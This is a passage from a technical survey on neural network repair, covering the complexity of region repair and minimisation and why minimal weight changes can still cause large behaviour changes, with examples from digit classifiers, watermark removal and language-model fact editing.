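If a tool could decide whether a region repair exists using polynomially many verifier calls and polynomial-time work between them, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This follows from the deduction above and Wurm's observation, made for backdoor detection, that solving a Sigma-2-P-complete problem this way would collapse the hierarchy.

When the weights lie on a finite grid, the counterexample loop always stops, because each counterexample rules out at least the current combination of weights. Each round consists of a repair problem at listed inputs, which is in NP for grid weights, and one verification. If the loop always finished within polynomially many rounds, using counterexamples with few digits, it would solve a Sigma-2-P-complete problem with polynomially many NP questions. So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial bounds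 the number of such rounds the loop needs, however fast each round is. Under the same assumption, repair problems can't in general be translated in polynomial time into a single mixed-integer program, because deciding whether such a program has a solution is in NP, and the translation would put all of Sigma-2-P in NP.

Rounding a continuous repair to the grid can undo it. This happened in the running example, and it would happen to every continuous repair in the one-clause example. Wurm therefore treats continuous search and grid search as different problems. A continuous search can still rule out grid repairs. If no weights within a range repair the network, no grid points within that range do either, so the smallest grid repair is at least as large as the smallest continuous one. Wurm recommends stating which of the two problems a tool solves.

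### Minimising networks

A similar question is whether a network can be replaced by a smaller one that gives the same outputs for every input. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that deciding whether a network is already minimal is in Pi-2-P, since a "no" means that there is a smaller network that agrees with the original on every input. The 2026 paper adds that this proof assumes weights with few digits. It is not known whether the proof can be made to work without that assumption, or whether the problem is Pi-2-P-complete.

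Deleting neurons resembles repair more closely, because it amounts to setting weights to 0. Deciding whether a particular set of neurons can be deleted without changing the function is co-NP-complete. Deciding whether any such set exists is in Sigma-2-P, and again nobody has proved completeness. A network can be larger than necessary even if deleting any of its neurons would change the function. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, and deleting either hidden neuron would change that, but a network with no hidden neurons can also compute x.

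Lee studies the fewest hidden neurons that a network with two hidden layers needs to approximate a given one within a small error. Finding this minimum is NP-hard for any fixed number d of inputs. In Lee's construction, the minimum is 0 if a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable and at least d + 2 if it is satisfiable, so even deciding whether the approximation needs any hidden neurons is hard.

Some related problems have been proved complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) considers the smallest set of input features that fixes a network's answer whatever values the other features take. Deciding whether k features are enough is Sigma-2-P-complete for multilayer networks, but takes polynomial time for a single neuron. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) study the search for circuits, parts of a network that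 account for some behaviour, and find that some versions are NP-complete and others Sigma-2-P-complete. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds a locally minimal circuit by removing components one at a time until every remaining one is essential, although a different circuit might be smaller.

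## Why the smallest weight change need not be the smallest change in behaviour

Most of the methods above minimise the size of the weight change to preserve the network's behaviour on other inputs. These two goals are related, because a small enough weight change can only have a small effect. The strength of this relation depends on the input, the layer and the scale of the network's weights, and in some experiments the smallest repair left a network useless.

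### How far a weight change can move the outputs

Each output is a weighted sum of hidden values. If only the output layer changes, an output moves by at most the L1 size of the change to its weights, multiplied by the largest hidden value. In the running example, one smallest L1 repair at (3, 4) raises the weight from h₂ to y₁ by 2. The hidden values there are 0 and 2, so y₁ can move by at most 4, and it does, from −2 to 2. At (100, 0) the hidden values are 100 and 200, and the same repair moves y₁ by 400.

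This bound gives a partial guarantee for other inputs. If the right label trails by g at the faulty input, where the largest hidden value is v, the smallest L1 repair of the output layer has size g/v. At another input, with largest hidden value u, the repair changes the lead of any label over any other by at most g·u/v. If u equals v, that input keeps its label as long as the label leads by more than g. The guarantee is therefore useful when g is small, but weakens as g grows.

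For a change to a hidden layer, the bound must also account for the later layers. ReLU never enlarges a difference between two values, so each later layer multiplies the largest difference by at most the largest L1 norm of any neuron's incoming weights. One repair of the running example raises both weights into h₁ by 0.75 and lowers both weights into h₂ by 0.75. The change to each neuron's weights has L1 norm 1.5 and the largest input is 4, so each hidden value moves by at most 6. The weights into each output have L1 norm 2, so each output can move by at most 12, though each actually moves by 2.25.

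In deep networks, the bound grows exponentially. If the factor is 5 per layer, five later layers multiply the difference by up to 3,125. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, quote a bound that holds when every layer may change. For a fully connected network with L layers of at most W neurons, the absolute changes in the outputs add up to at most

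(W·X + 1) · W · L² · R^(L−1) · δ,

where X is the largest absolute input value, δ is the L-infinity size of the weight change, and R limits the size of each layer's weight matrix. The bound shrinks to zero with δ, but a repair can't make δ as small as it likes, because the change has to be large enough to correct the fault.

### Large inputs amplify small changes

Majd and colleagues use a classifier with two hidden neurons to argue that a small repair can do damage far away:

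h₁ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + x₂ + 0.2)  h₂ = ReLU(0.01x₁ + x₂ − 0.11)

y₁ = 0.5h₁ + h₂ − 0.2  y₂ = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1

For the input (9, 0), the network outputs 0.8 and 3, so it assigns label 2, but the correct label is 1. Majd and colleagues write that raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects this error but also changes the label of (100, 20), which was already correct.

With the printed weights, neither happens. At (9, 0), h₂ rises only from 0 to 0.07, and the network outputs label 1 only if h₂ exceeds 1.1. Repairing (9, 0) therefore requires a weight above 1.21/9, or about 0.134. The paper's argument still holds after this correction, because the label of (100, 20) changes as soon as the weight exceeds 0.0986, so every value of this weight that repairs (9, 0) breaks (100, 20).

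Raising this one weight by just over 0.124 breaks (100, 20), even though it is the smallest L1 repair of the first layer. The smallest L-infinity repair of that layer has size 0.064, and it also breaks (100, 20) if it leaves the weights from x₂ unchanged.

The damage occurs because changing a weight shifts a neuron's sum by the change times the incoming value, which is 9 at the first input and 100 at the second. The L1 repair shifts the balance between the outputs by 2.2 at (9, 0), which is just enough to correct that input's label, and by about 25 at (100, 20), which is more than label 2's lead of 17.7.

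Adding (100, 20) to the list of inputs prevents this error. Also lowering the weight from x₂ into h₂ by 0.18 keeps the label of (100, 20) and has no effect at (9, 0), where x₂ is zero. But someone has to know in advance which inputs to list.

### One function, many sets of weights

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function the same, by the rescaling rule described earlier, but it changes which repair is smallest.

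Take the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), whose output at (1, 1) is 2. The specification requires an output of 3 there, and only the two output weights may change. Here are two networks that compute this function:

| Network | Hidden values at (1, 1) | Smallest L1 repair | Function after repair, for positive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1·ReLU(10x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | 10 and 1 | First output weight rises by 0.1 | 2x₁ + x₂ |
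| ReLU(x₁) + 0.1·ReLU(10x₂) | 1 and 10 | Second output weight rises by 0.1 | x₁ + 2x₂ |

The two networks gave the same output for every input before the repair, and the specification and the measure are the same. At (5, 1), one repaired network gives 11 and the other gives 7. These outputs differ only because the weights were scaled differently, so we can't judge which is better by the size of the weight change.

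The L2 and L-infinity sizes depend on scale too. In the first network, the smallest L-infinity repair raises both output weights by 1/11, which gives about 1.91x₁ + 1.09x₂. The L0 size doesn't depend on scale, because rescaling a network and its repaired version in the same way doesn't change which weights differ. But both repairs in the table change one weight, so L0 size can't be used to choose between them.

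Rescaling also shows that a large weight change can have no effect. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 is a large change under L1, L2 or L-infinity, but it leaves every output the same. Gonon and colleagues note that bounds based on these measures can therefore be arbitrarily pessimistic.

They propose a measure that rescaling can't affect. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output, then adds up the absolute changes in these products. In the example, each path has the product 1 in both networks, since 10 × 0.1 = 1, and both repairs have size 1. If no weight changes sign, the outputs move by at most this size times the largest absolute input value or 1, whichever is larger. The theorem covers convolutions and skip connections but not the attention layers of transformers.

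A deep network has far too many paths to list, but if only one layer may change, the measure reduces to a weighted L1 size. Each weight's change is multiplied by a constant that depends on the absolute values of the weights before and after it in the network. A linear program for the output layer can therefore minimise this measure as easily as the ordinary L1 size. For a single layer, the bound also holds when weights change sign.

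### Accuracy after the smallest repairs

Goldberger and colleagues measured how their smallest repairs affected a network's accuracy on ordinary digits. They trained a digit recogniser with 784 inputs, 150 hidden neurons and 10 outputs to 97% accuracy, and gave it 100 watermarks, the secret inputs with odd labels described earlier. They then computed the smallest output-layer changes that made the network drop one or more of those labels. The table shows the average accuracy after these changes, with the lowest in brackets.

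| Watermarks to remove | L-infinity | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% (86%) | 94% (56%) |
| 2 | 79% (76%) | 90% (56%) |
| 5 | 59% (47%) | 86% (51%) |
| 25 | 9.5% (0.3%) | not tried |
| 100 | 5% | not tried |

With its 100 watermarks removed, the network was less accurate than random guessing among ten digits, which would be right about 10% of the time. Yet the L-infinity size of that change was only 2.18, about six times the average of 0.34 for a single watermark.

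Repairs under the two measures did different kinds of damage. For the watermark that Goldberger and colleagues show in detail, the L1 repair changed one weight by about 35. Such a change affects all the digits that activate that weight's hidden neuron and no others, which probably explains why accuracy after L1 repairs ranged from 56% to 97%.

The L-infinity repair of the same watermark changed almost all of the layer's 1,500 weights, each by at most about 0.32. Only the old label and one rival have to change places, so changing their 300 weights would have been enough. But changing the other 1,200 by up to the same amount does not increase the repair's L-infinity size, so a solver may change them too. A second linear program could look for the repair with the smallest L1 size among those with the smallest L-infinity size. Goldberger and colleagues did not try this, so part of the accuracy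 loss may come from unnecessary changes.

Large changes in behaviour can also go undetected when only accuracy is measured. One L1 repair aimed at 5 watermarks removed 80, with no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. The repair also changed the labels of 75 inputs it did not target. This is useful to someone who wants to remove watermarks, but in a repair those 75 changes could be unnoticed errors.

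In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) measured how far the outputs of the repaired networks published by Goldberger and colleagues had moved on ordinary digits. On a scale where the largest possible change is 1, the average change was 0.089 after one watermark was removed, 0.481 after five and 0.955 after all 100. Fu and Li conclude that the weight change may be a "poor proxy" for the change in the network's function.

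Watermarks are a hard case. Training deliberately attached the odd labels to these inputs, so the wrong label may score far above the correct one. The damage was usually smaller when Refaeli and Katz repaired ordinary errors in another digit recogniser, and average accuracy stayed above 91% after output-layer repairs. The average L-infinity change for one input was about a tenth of the size for one watermark. Only 20 values entered that network's output layer, compared with 150 in the watermarked network. With fewer weights to adjust, closing an equally wide gap between label scores would normally take a larger change, so the gaps were probably much narrower for the ordinary errors.

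In Refaeli and Katz's experiments, smaller changes mostly went with higher accuracy. For one listed input, random search's two-layer repairs were on average more than ten times as large as greedy search's. The random-search repairs left accuracies from 19% to 93%, while greedy search never left less than 79% on the same problems. The relation isn't strict, though, since the single three-layer repair was larger than the average random-search repair but left higher accuracy than random search did on average.

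Fu and Li also tested Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, which finds the smallest change to one layer of a decoupled network. They used it to correct whole linear pieces of the function computed by a small collision-avoidance network. Repairing 10 pieces lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 89.6%, and 4% of the pieces they had checked as correct became wrong. Repairing 20 pieces lowered accuracy to 83.1%, and 8% of the pieces checked as correct became wrong.

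### Small edits to language models

Changing a single weight, the smallest possible change under L0, can severely damage a language model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set between one and six weights to zero in each of five models, at positions that earlier work had linked to unusually large neuron values. In Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights, zeroing one of them lowered accuracy on a test of four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing.

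The size of the edited weights doesn't explain the collapse. In OLMo-1B, where no weight was larger than 0.83, zeroing two weights cut accuracy from 60.6% to 27.0%. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found in each of five other models, and accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. The larger of the two weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.20, so that harmless edit was larger under L-infinity than the damaging edit to OLMo-1B.

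They also compared training two different sets of 4,096 weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B. Accuracy fell to 26.3% when they trained only the weights they had ranked highest, and rose to 64.2% when they trained only randomly chosen ones. They ran the random version only once, but the gap is very large for two edits with the same L0 budget.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, offer a better way to find sensitive weights, which is to multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. This score measures how the loss responds to a relative change in the weight, such as 1%. In a model with three billion weights, zeroing about 1,500 of the highest- or lowest-scoring ones brought average performance on most of the tests close to zero. Zeroing the same number chosen by magnitude alone, or by gradient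 alone, did much less harm. The score also avoids the problem of scale, because if rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, its gradient becomes ten times smaller and the product stays the same.

The damage need not grow in proportion to the edit. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) switched off whole neurons in a model with 70 billion parameters and asked it for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron off, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. Switching off a neuron is equivalent to zeroing all its outgoing weights, so these edits involve many more weights than those of Subramanian and colleagues. But they show that testing a slightly smaller edit can make the full edit seem much safer than it is.

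An edit that has almost no effect at first can have a larger one after further training. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes a perturbation of size 0.00001 to a model's weights at a sensitive moment in its training. After 200 more training steps, the perturbed and unperturbed copies differed in their most likely next word in 35.7% of cases and in 16.2% of their benchmark answers, although their average loss was nearly the same. This matters for repair if someone keeps training the network afterwards.

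There is just as much evidence that large weight changes can have small effects. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pruning, which sets many weights to zero, and quantisation both alter a model's weights substantially while largely preserving its performance. These methods spread their changes over weights that can be altered with little loss of performance.

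The number of weights an edit changes also differs from the amount of information it contains. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, and brought a model with eight billion parameters to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. Fixed matrices spread the effect of those 13 numbers over whole layers, so the edit is large under L0 even though its description is tiny.

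### Measuring the change in behaviour instead

If the size of a weight change is an unreliable measure of how much behaviour changes, one can minimise a measure of the change in behaviour directly. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* that researchers already use "minimal" in both senses. Some minimise the distance between the old and new weights, and others minimise the difference in performance.

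Repair methods usually limit the loss of performance with retained data, meaning examples on which the network should keep working. NNRepLayer adds the squared error on such examples to its objective. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) instead allows the repaired network's accuracy on clean data to fall by no more than a fixed tolerance. Both need examples with known right answers, and neither measures performance on inputs unlike those examples. A limit on accuracy also allows individual answers to change even when accuracy stays the same, since two networks that are each 97% accurate can disagree on up to 6% of inputs.

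We can compare the repaired network's outputs with the original's on any realistic input, without knowing the right answers. Suppose we minimise the sum of squared output changes on a sample, and that in the rescaling example the sample contains only (5, 1), where the original output is 6. Both versions of the network then have the same best repair, 0.75x₁ + 2.25x₂ for positive inputs, because the objective depends only on outputs and not on how the weights are scaled. This repair gives the required 3 at (1, 1) and still gives 6 at (5, 1). But at (1, 5), which is not in the sample, the output rises from 6 to 12.

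For the output layer, this objective is a weighted norm of the weight change. The outputs change by Δ·v, where Δ is the matrix of weight changes and v is the list of hidden values, so changes count for more if they multiply values that are often large. The optimiser needs only a table of the average products of pairs of hidden values, not the sample itself. In a hidden layer, the same norm measures the change in that layer's sums, which is easy to minimise but only indirectly related to the outputs. A mixed-integer program that minimises the output change exactly needs on/off variables for every input in the sample.

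#### Lessons from editing facts in language models

Researchers who edit facts in language models use these weighted norms at a much larger scale. They try to change one layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as a new head of government, while leaving its other knowledge alone. AlphaEdit, a popular method, forbids changes on retained text rather than just penalising them. It permits only weight changes Δ for which Δ·v = 0 for every vector v of hidden values recorded from that text.

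Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, explain why this fails in practice. The recorded hidden values usually span every possible direction, so only a change of zero meets the condition exactly. AlphaEdit therefore ignores directions in which the recorded values are small, so each edit slightly disturbs the retained knowledge. Over 2,000 edits of one model, these disturbances added up and often exceeded those of an older method that used only a penalty. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) adds that even the theoretical guarantee covers only the fixed sample of knowledge used to compute the permitted directions.

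*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's restriction on directions hardly mattered at its default settings, where it removed only a few dozen directions out of thousands. Switching it off left the results almost the same. Varying the strength of a separate penalty on the plain L2 size of the update changed the results dramatically, and the model collapsed when the penalty was very weak. Much of the protection therefore came from keeping the weight change small. A stricter restriction on directions protected unrelated facts better, but many of the intended edits then failed.

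Their own method replaces the plain penalty with a weighted one,

Σ Fᵢⱼ · Δᵢⱼ²,

where Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. This is a diagonal estimate of the Fisher information, which describes how strongly a model's predictions react to small changes in its weights. For small updates, half of this sum approximates the average divergence between the old and new predictions. The approximation ignores interactions between weights. Rescaling has no effect on the sum, because a change that becomes ten times larger meets a squared gradient that becomes a hundred times smaller.

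Yang and colleagues estimate these factors once, from 1,000 examples, and then compute each update with a closed formula. On a standard test with three models, the average score was 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than with AlphaEdit. The gain over AlphaEdit, whose protection came mostly from an unweighted penalty, is modest, and there is no guarantee for any particular input.

#### Guarantees beyond a sample

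To control the change across a region, one can add a requirement to the specification that, at every input in the region, no output differs from the original network's by more than a limit t. A complete verifier can check this by running the original and repaired networks side by side. The counterexample loop for region repair then works as before, except that it minimises t. If only the output layer may change, checking the corners of the linear pieces is again enough, so a single linear program can replace the loop, though it may be exponentially large.

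The smallest weight change is sometimes also the smallest change in behaviour. In the running example, the smallest L-infinity repair of the output layer for the square around (3, 4) has size 1.1. It changes each output by up to 3.85 within the square, and no other output-layer repair has a smaller maximum change, because h₂ is the only active neuron there.

A still stronger requirement is that nothing changes outside the faulty region, which changing weights can rarely achieve. For example, altering a first-layer neuron's outgoing weight affects every input on one side of a flat boundary, however far away. Fu and Li confine the change by adding a small patch network whose output is zero except in and very near the faulty piece. This adds neurons, so it is not a repair in the sense used here. In their collision-avoidance network, each patched piece needed 66 new parameters on average, and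 patching all 87 faulty pieces added more parameters than the roughly 3,000 in the original network.

Accuracy on ordinary digits was 96.8% both before and after the patches removed all 100 watermarks. Such precise patches also correct little beyond their targets. When Fu and Li repaired 100 misclassified test images of another digit recogniser, accuracy on the 10,000 test images rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, no more than the 100 repaired images would account for.

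The table compares the objectives when only the output layer may change, except in the last row, which adds neurons instead.

| What to minimise or limit | What it needs | How to compute it | What it guarantees elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size (L1 or L-infinity) | Nothing beyond the repair problem | Linear program | Bounds on output changes, often very loose |
| Squared error on retained data | Inputs with right answers | Convex quadratic program | Nothing outside the data |
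| Output change on a sample | Inputs without answers | Convex quadratic program | Nothing outside the sample |
| Weight size weighted by sensitivity | Gradients on a sample | Convex quadratic program | Nothing exact; an estimate for small changes |
| Largest output change in a region | A description of the region | Linear program over corners, or a verifier in a loop | A limit at every input in the region |
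| Change outside a faulty piece | Extra neurons | Linear program for each piece | No change except in and next to the piece |

### The case for weight size

The strongest practical argument for minimising the size of the weight change is that it requires no data. The person repairing a network may have only its weights and one known error, because the training data is private or lost. They then can't use an objective based on a sample unless someone invents the inputs. *LOKI* (2026), a recent method for editing language models without stored data, uses the weights to estimate which directions are safe. This works only if the model's internal values still resemble those from its training. *LOKI* also limits the size of the update.

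The size of a weight change is also easy to minimise. For the output layer, this is a linear program whose size doesn't depend on how much behaviour one hopes to preserve. When a hidden layer changes, objectives based on outputs need more computation for each additional input whose output should be preserved.

The smallest weight change often preserves a network's other behaviour better than less careful methods do. When Fu and Li repaired 100 misclassified digits using Sotoudeh and Thakur's method for finding the smallest change, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 96.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same digits lowered it to 81.9%. Retraining reached 99.0% but needed the original training data. In language models, Liu and colleagues observed that general knowledge collapsed once the accumulated weight change became large, and that a method which kept the total smaller preserved this knowledge for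 longer. Shrinking every update was less successful because it made the edits less effective.

But changing only a few parameters doesn't guarantee that a network is still safe. Wurm writes that a patch must be "small enough that the rest of the safety case survives", and measures its size by the number of changed parameters. Changing the single weight in Mistral-7B would meet any limit on that number. A property that a verifier proved for the original network therefore needs a new proof after the repair, unless the bounds on the output change are tight enough for the old proof to still apply.

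A repair method can also minimise the weight change while preserving chosen behaviour. If the list includes the most important inputs that the network already classifies correctly, such as (100, 20) in Majd and colleagues' classifier, minimising the weight change selects only among repairs that preserve the behaviour on those inputs.
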